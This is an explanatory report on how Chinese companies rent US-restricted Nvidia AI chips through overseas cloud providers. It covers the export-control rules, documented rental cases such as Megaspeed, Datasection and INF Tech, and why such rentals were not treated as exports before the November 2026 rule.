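# Chinese companies' rental of restricted AI chips through overseas cloud providers

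## How a company uses chips it is not allowed to buy

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Developers need these chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia, to train AI models and to run them for users. A Chinese company that cannot buy the chips has often been able to rent them. It pays the operator of a data center outside China, sends its work there over the internet and gets the results back.

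In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) compared the chips Chinese companies could buy with those they could rent. Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese customers, and it could sell the older H200 only under license, reportedly with a cap of 75,000 chips per customer. Chinese companies could rent both chips, including Blackwells, without a cap.

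### What a rental consists of

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards institute, defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. Customers can take up and give back these resources with little effort by the provider.

An AI developer usually wants a cluster, which is hundreds or thousands of chips wired together to work on one job. It may reserve the cluster for a few hours or for years. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have booked much of the capacity planned for Southeast Asia in contracts of five to seven years. The customer copies its data and code to the provider's storage and starts the job from its own office, which can be in Shanghai. If the job is to train a model, the chips process the data and adjust the model's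 weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, and the customer downloads them when training ends. The chips stay in the provider's racks throughout, and the provider supplies the electricity, cooling and repairs.

A company that rents chips owns none of them when the contract ends, may have to share capacity with others, and depends on the operator's schedule for new equipment, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* points out. Some uses also require a chip on site, and Tan gives the examples of autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions. But Tan considers cloud access more than sufficient for training frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

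Providers sell three kinds of cloud service, which differ in how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and runs any software it likes on them, including the operating system, while the provider controls the hardware. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds managed tools that the customer uses to build its own software or models. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer only uses a finished program, such as a chatbot or an email system. A company that wants to train its own large model will mostly look for IaaS, so the dispute over Chinese rentals is largely about IaaS.

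### The rules on the chips themselves

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the relevant export controls, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They apply when someone exports an item from the United States, reexports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country to a new user or a new use. BIS long held that renting out computing power did not count as any of these. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this view to a 2009 advisory opinion.

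BIS gives each kind of controlled item a classification number. The most important for AI are 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and servers that contain them. In this report, "controlled chips" means hardware in either category, which a seller may not send to China without a license.

BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips are advanced enough to restrict. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training since 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses the same ratio, equating 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 H100s. Because TPP can be added up across chips, BIS can also use it to set a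 limit for a whole data center. Its newest rule sets that limit at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s.

Researchers usually estimate a country's or company's computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

Whether a seller needs an export license depends on the buyer as well as the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the headquarters test, which requires a license to sell restricted chips if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS lists the embargoed countries, including China, in Country Group D:5. The test applies wherever the buyer is located, so a supplier needs a license to sell to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, as it would for the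 parent.

The Entity List names particular foreign companies, institutes and people that may receive US-controlled items only under license. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Chinese AI company that is not on the list still falls under the headquarters test when it tries to buy controlled chips.

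### Four rental arrangements, and smuggling

A Chinese customer sees much the same thing on its screen whoever owns the chips, but how the law treats the arrangement depends on who owns them and where they are. Four arrangements are common, and in all of them the chips stay outside China. Smugglers instead ship chips into China in breach of the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

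In the simplest arrangement, an American provider rents out chips in a data center in the United States. The provider may be a hyperscaler (a very large general cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft) or a neocloud (a smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips). No chip leaves the country, so nobody exports anything. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent this way, though there is much less information about it than about rentals elsewhere. Tan thinks the likely reason for the difference is that Chinese companies know the US government can gather intelligence much more easily inside its own borders.

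An American provider can also rent out chips that it keeps in a data center abroad. Shipping the chips there is an export, so the EAR apply to the shipment, but the chips go to an American company that may lawfully have them in that country and that keeps them. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering Nvidia servers outside China to Chinese companies, including AI startups. "Skirt" is a fair word because the provider, unlike a smuggler, had no need to hide the chips or lie about where they were going.

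A third-country neocloud is headquartered outside the United States and China. It buys chips, installs them in a country such as Malaysia, and sells access to Chinese customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The purchase was lawful as long as the operator was not Chinese and the country was permitted.

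This arrangement is also the easiest for an outsider to confuse with smuggling. An operator that plans to rent out its chips places the same order with the same supplier as one that plans to send them on to China, and the difference appears only later, when the chips either stay in the racks or are moved. US officials suspect Megaspeed itself of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

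Finally, a Chinese company can use an overseas data center that belongs to its own subsidiary. This is rental only in a loose sense, since the parent may be paying itself, though a Chinese cloud company can also rent the capacity to other Chinese firms. The headquarters test makes this the most restricted of the four arrangements. Abroad, the subsidiary can lawfully use controlled chips that it bought before the test took effect in November 2023, or chips for which its supplier has a license. Otherwise it has to rent from a non-Chinese owner, which makes the case one of the other three arrangements with a subsidiary as the tenant. If it obtains controlled chips abroad through a front company, it takes part in a breach of the EAR even if the chips never enter China.

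Export controls do not stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in the United States from buying advanced chips for use there, because the chips do not leave the country. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, published in May 2023 by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, gave the example of an Alibaba Cloud data center in Virginia. Tan described the law the same way three years later, saying that sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports, even if the companies have foreign parents.

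Export controls apply to data centers inside China whoever owns them, so a US cloud company needs a license to ship controlled chips to its own facility there, just as a Chinese company does. In 2023 CSET noted that data centers in China had to rely on chips acquired before October 2022, unless they used smuggled ones.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current chip controls on 7 October 2022, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernization and surveillance. A year later it added the headquarters test and extended the license requirement to more countries. In December 2024 it added 140 names to the Entity List and introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).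 The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have set up a worldwide licensing system with national caps on chip imports, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Policy on direct sales then loosened. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), dated 15 January 2026, officials judge each application to sell certain chips to China on its merits instead of presuming denial. This reopened a path for the H200 just as interest in restricting remote access was growing in Congress, a combination that the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes as "mixed signals". The latest step is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and also formally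 repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

For years, Chinese companies could in most cases lawfully rent controlled chips outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send such chips to a data center if it knows the data center will serve companies headquartered in China on a large scale.

### Three positions on rental

People who want remote access controlled the way chip sales are argue that it makes no sense to forbid selling a chip to a customer but let the same customer use it over a network. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. Many who share this view also support the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add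 remote access to export law and give BIS explicit power over it.

Others agree that the chips should stay out of China but would rather rent them to Chinese customers than sell them. They consider rental safer because a provider can cut off a customer's access to a rented chip but not to one it has sold. Rental may also give US intelligence agencies some view of what Chinese developers are doing. Tan thinks Congress should weigh that advantage before it bans these rentals.

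The third position is to leave access open. Its supporters expect restrictions to cost American companies business and push data centers in other countries toward Chinese chips. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in open access, argues that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology.

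## What Chinese companies are known to have rented

Journalists uncovered most of what is public about these rentals. They sometimes worked from documents such as tenders, customs data and company filings, but more often relied on anonymous sources. Documents are usually better evidence that a deal existed, though they may not show whether the chips arrived or who used them.

### Purchases from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle

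Chinese universities and other state bodies publish tenders for many of their purchases. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 of these documents from the previous year. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, VOA's reprint of the Reuters article, reports that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), but dealt with Chinese resellers rather than AWS itself.

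The sums reported in Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* were small. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's H100 and the older A100, neither of which Nvidia may sell to China. Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College, a vocational college, paid 85,000 yuan for an account that would give it access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. AWS disputed that case, saying that most of the money went on skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS because it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba for its language model, but it told Reuters that it did not go through with the purchase.

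Three of the 11 wanted American AI models rather than chips. A state-backed center for chip-design software paid 600,000 yuan for an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3, a model from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic said it does not allow customers in China. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the carmaker Changan looked for a reseller that could set up the same access.

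The other five tenders name no cloud provider. The largest came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), which wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each for an unspecified purpose. Tsinghua University planned to rent ten or more such servers for almost half a million yuan. Where Reuters could identify a supplier, it was a Chinese company, and Chinese data centers could lawfully keep running A100s they had bought before October 2022. Some of the five tenders may therefore have been for chips inside China. This makes them weak evidence that Chinese institutes rented Nvidia chips abroad, though they are good evidence that the institutes wanted the chips.

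One of the five, the Southern University of Science and Technology, paid 196,000 yuan for four months on a single server with eight A100s, or about $1.20 per chip-hour if the server was never idle. At that price, Shenzhen University's budget would have bought about the same amount of computing, which is far too little to train a large language model. Only the USTC order was much larger. Its 4,000 A100s would equal roughly 1,250 H100s, which is above the November 2026 rule's limit of about 760 for a data center. BIS added USTC to the Entity List in May 2024, two months after the tender, for acquiring American quantum-computing technology that could help China's military.

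AWS told Reuters that it complies with all applicable US laws inside and outside China. Microsoft did not respond. After Reuters asked Amazon for comment, the company added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts explaining that some services were not available in its China regions. It also removed several promotional posts.

Private companies do not publish tenders, so the evidence for their rentals from American providers comes from news reporting. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from the American company Oracle. It cited two people with knowledge of the arrangement. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal with other providers, according to two people who took part in the talks. Alibaba and Tencent had discussed with Nvidia how they might obtain chips for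 data centers they would run themselves in the United States, according to one person.

According to Engadget's *TikTok's AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips*, two small American providers refused to rent H100 servers to ByteDance and China Telecom because the deals seemed to go against the spirit of the chip restrictions. The providers apparently knew who was asking, and they did not claim the law required them to refuse.

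### Why rentals inside the United States leave few traces

A provider that builds a cluster in Malaysia for a Chinese customer leases a building and has to import the servers, and the shipments appear in trade data. If it pledges assets to a customer or lender, the pledge appears in a corporate register. A listed provider also announces large contracts to its shareholders. Much of the documentary evidence on the overseas cases below comes from such records.

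An American provider can rent out part of a cluster it already runs in Virginia without shipping anything across a border or constructing a new building, and neither side has to publish the contract. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers who train large AI models and to report certain training runs to regulators, but it had not finalized the rule when Reuters published its review that August.

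Even the AWS tenders do not show that anyone used chips in the United States, because AWS runs data centers in many countries and a customer with an overseas account can choose among them. Tan may also be right that Chinese companies avoid the United States because US intelligence agencies can watch them there. An outsider cannot easily tell whether there were only a few rentals or more that nobody recorded.

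### Servers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan

One Chinese company rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center and had engineers carry its data there instead of sending it over the internet, according to Huang and Lin's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025) in the Wall Street Journal. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers loaded the data at the data center, planning to train a model and take it home. The Malaysian government was checking the story a few days after the report, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

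The Journal later traced one group of chips from the manufacturer to the renter, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells the investigation. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres found a customer, the Shanghai startup INF Tech, for a possible cluster in Indonesia. After INF Tech signed a contract, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks from Aivres for about $100 million and installed them in Jakarta by October 2025. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so INF Tech got access to 2,304. Each chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, which makes the cluster equivalent to roughly 5,800 H100s.

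INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. Its founder also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and people from the university reportedly took part in the negotiations. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. The chips stayed in Jakarta, although PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked* wrongly reports that they made their way to China. The article also reports that Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, which troubled critics more than anything else about the chain.

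Tencent's deal in Japan is several times larger. Datasection, a Tokyo company that used to sell marketing services, buys Blackwell chips and rents them out. In December 2025, the Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Tencent was using Datasection's chips near Osaka (Benzinga, 2025). Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer, which the newspaper identified as Tencent (Wccftech, *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*). Datasection announced the 15,000 chips for data centers in both Osaka and Sydney, though news reports often place them all in Japan (Stocktwits, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*).

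Datasection's announcements support the number of chips and the claim that the customer is a very large cloud company, but it was unnamed people who identified that customer as Tencent. When Barron's asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, whether the customer was Tencent, he replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. Nvidia defended such deals in general, saying that the export rules are designed to let approved firms build and operate clouds outside controlled countries.

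Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Blackwell B200 chips for Osaka, backed by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. If the contract covers only those chips, the customer pays about $3.10 per chip-hour, and Datasection takes in about one and a half times the purchase price over three years. The larger figures, $1.2 billion for 15,000 chips over three years, give almost the same hourly price.

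ByteDance's reported plans are larger still, and less certain. Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs* relayed a report in The Information that the company would spend up to $7 billion in 2025 on access to Nvidia chips outside China. ByteDance denied it. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia with some 36,000 B200 chips. Reuters could not verify the account (*ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026). Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres for more than $2.5 billion. It was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, according to Newswav's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*, so it would have had to grow about 25-fold. The report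 is evidence of a plan, but it does not show that ByteDance has rented the 36,000 chips.

ByteDance reportedly wanted the chips for AI research and development outside China and for its customers around the world. Awesome Capital's *ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI* (2026) reports that Aolani told Reuters it follows all applicable export controls and intends to serve several companies. There is otherwise little direct evidence of what Chinese companies do with their rented chips. The article on MEXC's website cites people familiar with the operations who say that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all train models outside China.

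### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed's business is the best documented, partly because many people have investigated it. The company split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and its Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* took that figure from records on ImportGenius, a trade data service. Megaspeed placed chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely.

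On 1 December 2026 Reuters described 110 internal Megaspeed records of contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. AsiaOne carried the main article as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The total overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans and amendments and counts some transactions more than once. Reuters could not establish which deals the parties completed, who used all of the equipment, or whether anyone obtained US licenses where the law required them.

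The main customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and another of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, both from March 2025. Both entries amend the same agreement, which runs to March 2028, so they may partly cover the same machines. Other Apex entries include a $445 million agreement for 2,248 modules and a $340 million project in Indonesia.

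Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered mostly from Aivres. It recorded $578 million for 2,362 servers with H100 chips, $547 million for 2,248 servers with H200s, and, in July 2025, $804 million for 249 modules of the GB300, a later Blackwell design. Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary agreed to buy $22 million of other components for 85 Blackwell racks that it planned to install in Bangkok.

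Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers, and Apex agreed to take the same number of modules. A further agreement, listed with Apex's at $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). A rack of 72 Blackwell chips performs 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, so 249 racks would provide exactly that capacity. Reuters did not report this match, and it could be a coincidence, but Megaspeed appears to have ordered the 249 modules for Alibaba's subsidiary.

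The deposits are also unusually large for a rental. Both March 2025 entries come to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its racks, and Speedmatrix paid about $3.2 million for each GB300 module before extra components. If Apex's systems were racks of the same kind, its deposits were roughly equal to the full price of the hardware.

*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites public filings showing that Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex under an agreement of 18 June 2024. The pledge, which was still active on 11 November 2026, gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. In May 2026 Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba had used Apex to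 finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. One person familiar with the deal told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies in return for a pledge on assets. The same person said that data center companies and their customers often make such arrangements, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

The filings and internal records show a financial relationship between Alibaba and Megaspeed, but not who used the chips or whether anyone in China logged in to them. The evidence for the rental itself comes from news reports, including a Bloomberg report that names Alibaba as a Megaspeed customer, as retold by the Thai newspaper Thairath.

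| Renter | Provider and place | Chips | Money | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS, through a reseller; place unknown | A100 and H100, number unknown | $28,000 | Unspecified | Tender, March 2024 |
| USTC institute | Unknown; possibly in China | 4,000 A100s | Unknown | Unspecified | Tender, March 2024 |
| ByteDance | Oracle, United States | Unknown | Unknown | AI computing | Two unnamed people, 2024 |
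| Employer of the four engineers | Data center in Malaysia | About 300 servers | Unknown | Training a model | Wall Street Journal, June 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwells | $100 million for the hardware | AI for finance and health | Wall Street Journal investigation, 2025; replies from the companies |
| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 Blackwells | Over $1.2 billion in contracts | Not stated | Company announcements for the chips, unnamed people for Tencent, 2025 |
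| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | Over $2.5 billion for the hardware | Research outside China, global customers | Unnamed people, March 2026 |
| Alibaba, through Apex | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | Up to 615 Blackwell systems in one entry | $2.12 billion deposit for those systems | Not stated | Internal records and corporate filings, 2024 to 2026 |

### Where rental ends and suspected diversion begins

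Megaspeed is accused of passing chips on to China, an accusation nobody has made about Datasection or Indosat. The New York Times noted that even a rental could be unlawful if the provider was acting on behalf of a Chinese company.

US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In December 2025, according to MEXC, Bloomberg reported that the company had imported billions of dollars' worth of chips that did not appear to match what was running in its known data centers. The gap would be strong evidence of smuggling if investigators knew of every Megaspeed site. Otherwise, the missing chips may be in a warehouse or an undiscovered building. Nvidia repeatedly said it had seen no evidence of smuggling, but it put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed this on 17 November 2026 in a statement summarized in ChinaTechNews'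 *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five affiliated companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that they had diverted anything. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, and as of 25 November no authority had found that it broke the US rules.

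Three days later, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. Chips in Shanghai are not an overseas rental, and the link to the founder does not show that they passed through Megaspeed.

### Why so much of this happens around Johor

Malaysia appears in more of the large cases than any other country, and much of its data center construction is in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. Many Chinese companies have set up their overseas offices in Singapore, which also has the region's main banks and undersea cables. But Singapore has less land and electricity to spare than Johor, and its government approved no new data centers between 2019 and early 2022. A company can keep its office and contracts in Singapore and put its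 servers an hour's drive away in Johor. Megaspeed divided its business similarly, with its headquarters in Singapore and its largest equipment orders in the name of its Malaysian subsidiary. The internal records include about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between the two.

The export rules also made these rentals easier, because until November 2026 a supplier could generally ship controlled chips to a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia without a license. Stan reports that the new rule ends this for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

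In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement with the Malaysian company YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of data center capacity, with a bank guarantee of $300 million. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 96 megawatts could power at most about 800 racks. A second deal, still a proposal in August 2025, would have added a 100-megawatt site for $781 million.

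Tan's figure of five to seven years for Chinese bookings in the region fits these building leases better than the known chip contracts. Tencent's contracts with Datasection run for three years, with options to extend, and Apex's main agreement with Megaspeed ends in March 2028. An operator that signs a seven-year lease to serve a customer with a three-year contract has to find another tenant for the remaining four years, so it has a strong reason to ask for longer bookings or large deposits. Chinese customers are only part of the boom. Google, Oracle and Microsoft also made multibillion-dollar deals in Malaysia over the 18 months to June 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

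*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies lawfully rent Nvidia chips overseas. The review followed the appearance of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Three people told Reuters that by early November Chinese companies expected new restrictions and were trying to reserve capacity abroad beforehand. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported on 12 November, four days before BIS announced its rule, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing overseas chips and that smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia.

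## Why renting computing power was not an export

A Chinese company that rented Nvidia chips in Jakarta or Osaka generally needed no US license, and neither did the provider. The chips were still under US jurisdiction. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the EAR cover every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that depend on American technology. But the license requirements for chips apply only when someone exports, reexports or transfers one, so the legal question is whether a rental is any of these.

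The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) and the agency's guidance on reexports define exports and reexports mainly as shipments or transmissions across a border. When an engineer in Shanghai trains a model on a server in Jakarta, data cross the border in both directions, but the chip stays in Jakarta, so it is not exported or reexported.

The in-country transfer is a harder case because nothing has to move. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it in *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. One could argue that a customer who rents a whole cluster for three years has become its end user. BIS read "end user" broadly in its October 2023 chip rule, where it told a commenter that even a firm that takes in a machine for repair or storage becomes a new end user. It made an exception for a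 repairer who comes to the authorized user's site, as long as that user keeps possession and control of the machine. A cloud provider also keeps possession of its chips, so the exception suggests that a rental is not a transfer, but BIS was writing about repairs and did not mention rentals.

### The opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

BIS had dealt with cloud services more directly in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies that ask how the EAR apply to their circumstances. In October 2008 a company asked about services that store customers' data or run programs on it. The company said a provider could not see which application a customer was running. It asked whether the service was subject to the EAR, whether the provider counted as the exporter of the results, and whether the provider had to ask about a customer's nationality.

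The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on 13 January 2009 that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about nationality. But a provider does export if it sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR, such as a private program for connecting to the service. The EAR also cover manuals, instructions and consulting that teach the customer how to use the service, unless they are publicly available. A US provider still needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist certain weapons programs.

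BIS also reasoned that the provider is not normally the exporter of a computation's results, because the user gets the main benefit from sending them abroad. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a foreign user cannot be the exporter either. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) observed that BIS had put the burden of compliance on cloud users rather than providers. That works for an American engineering firm that stores controlled designs in the cloud, but much less well for a customer in Shanghai, whom BIS can hardly inspect or fine.

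The second opinion, *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, is dated 11 January 2011 and appears in the *Advisory Opinions* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. A cloud provider's foreign technicians may be able to see such material in customers' files. Latham & Watkins report that BIS decided the provider did not need licenses for these technicians, because it is not the exporter of what its customers store. The opinion has little direct bearing on Chinese rentals, but it confirmed that BIS looked first to the customer as the exporter.

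The third opinion concerned an online store whose customers run programs on the seller's server without downloading them. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security found no export of software, because the user only sends in data and gets processed data back. It added that there might still be an export of technology.

The company had also asked about certain encryption software, which it could not send to some foreign governments without a license. BIS replied that those governments could use the software on an American server without a license. It also said that the company could place the software on a server in most foreign countries, and that the governments' use of it there would not be a reexport. This is the closest parallel in the three opinions to the later chip rentals in Malaysia. In both cases, a controlled item is lawfully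 in a third country, and a customer who could not have received it without a license uses it over a network.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed on his own hard drive. Critics of chip rentals later made much the same complaint about hardware.

BIS warned in 2009 that other facts could lead to other obligations, and the service it had in mind was quite different from INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta. In 2008, cloud customers shared a changing pool of machines. The operator of a dedicated cluster knows which machines its customer uses and, for a contract as large as INF Tech's, will usually know something about the customer too. But BIS had based its answer on the fact that the provider ships nothing to the user, which is also true of a dedicated cluster.

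### Why the gap came to matter

For more than a decade, the main export-control worry about the cloud was that secrets would leak through it, for example if a company stored controlled designs on a server that foreign staff could read. BIS addressed this worry when it amended the EAR for cloud users in 2016. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS let companies keep unclassified technology and source code on foreign servers without this counting as an export, provided they encrypted the material end to end and did not intentionally store it in an embargoed country.

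Nobody had much reason to worry about the computing power itself, because Chinese companies could buy ordinary servers at home. Renting them abroad was convenient, but it didn't give the companies anything the United States was trying to deny them.

This changed in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict chips because of the amount of computing they can do. BIS said that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Most controlled goods are useful only to someone who has the object itself, as a missile builder must have the guidance unit. An AI developer, however, can train a model on chips in another country and download the result. Renting therefore gives the developer most of what the chip control was meant to withhold, even though the provider ships nothing that the control covers.

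### Chips in the United States and chips in third countries

People often speak of a single "cloud loophole", but there are two gaps with different legal causes.

Using chips that stay in the United States involves no export, so a Chinese company's American subsidiary can buy them for a data center in Virginia. The rules on deemed exports do not apply, because under § 734.13 they cover technology and source code but not hardware. The same section treats a change of ownership or control inside the United States as an export only when the hardware is a spacecraft. Since the subsidiary may buy the chips outright, its parent may also rent time on them.

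Shipping the chips to a third country is an export, whether they come from the United States or from a factory in Asia under rules that treat many foreign-made chips like American ones. BIS can require a license for that shipment. The gap arises because the buyer is a non-Chinese company in a permitted country, and BIS does not regard renting out the computing power as another export.

BIS can make a license for a shipment to Malaysia depend on who will use the chips there. Chips that never leave Virginia involve no shipment to license, so BIS would need authority over the sale or the service itself.

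### One cluster, three customers

Take a cluster of 1,000 H100s in 2025, and a Shanghai company that wants to train a model on it.

The company could first try to buy the cluster and install it in Shanghai. The supplier would need a license because H100s are controlled for China. Under the policy then in force, BIS would presume that it should refuse the license, so the company would almost certainly not get the chips.

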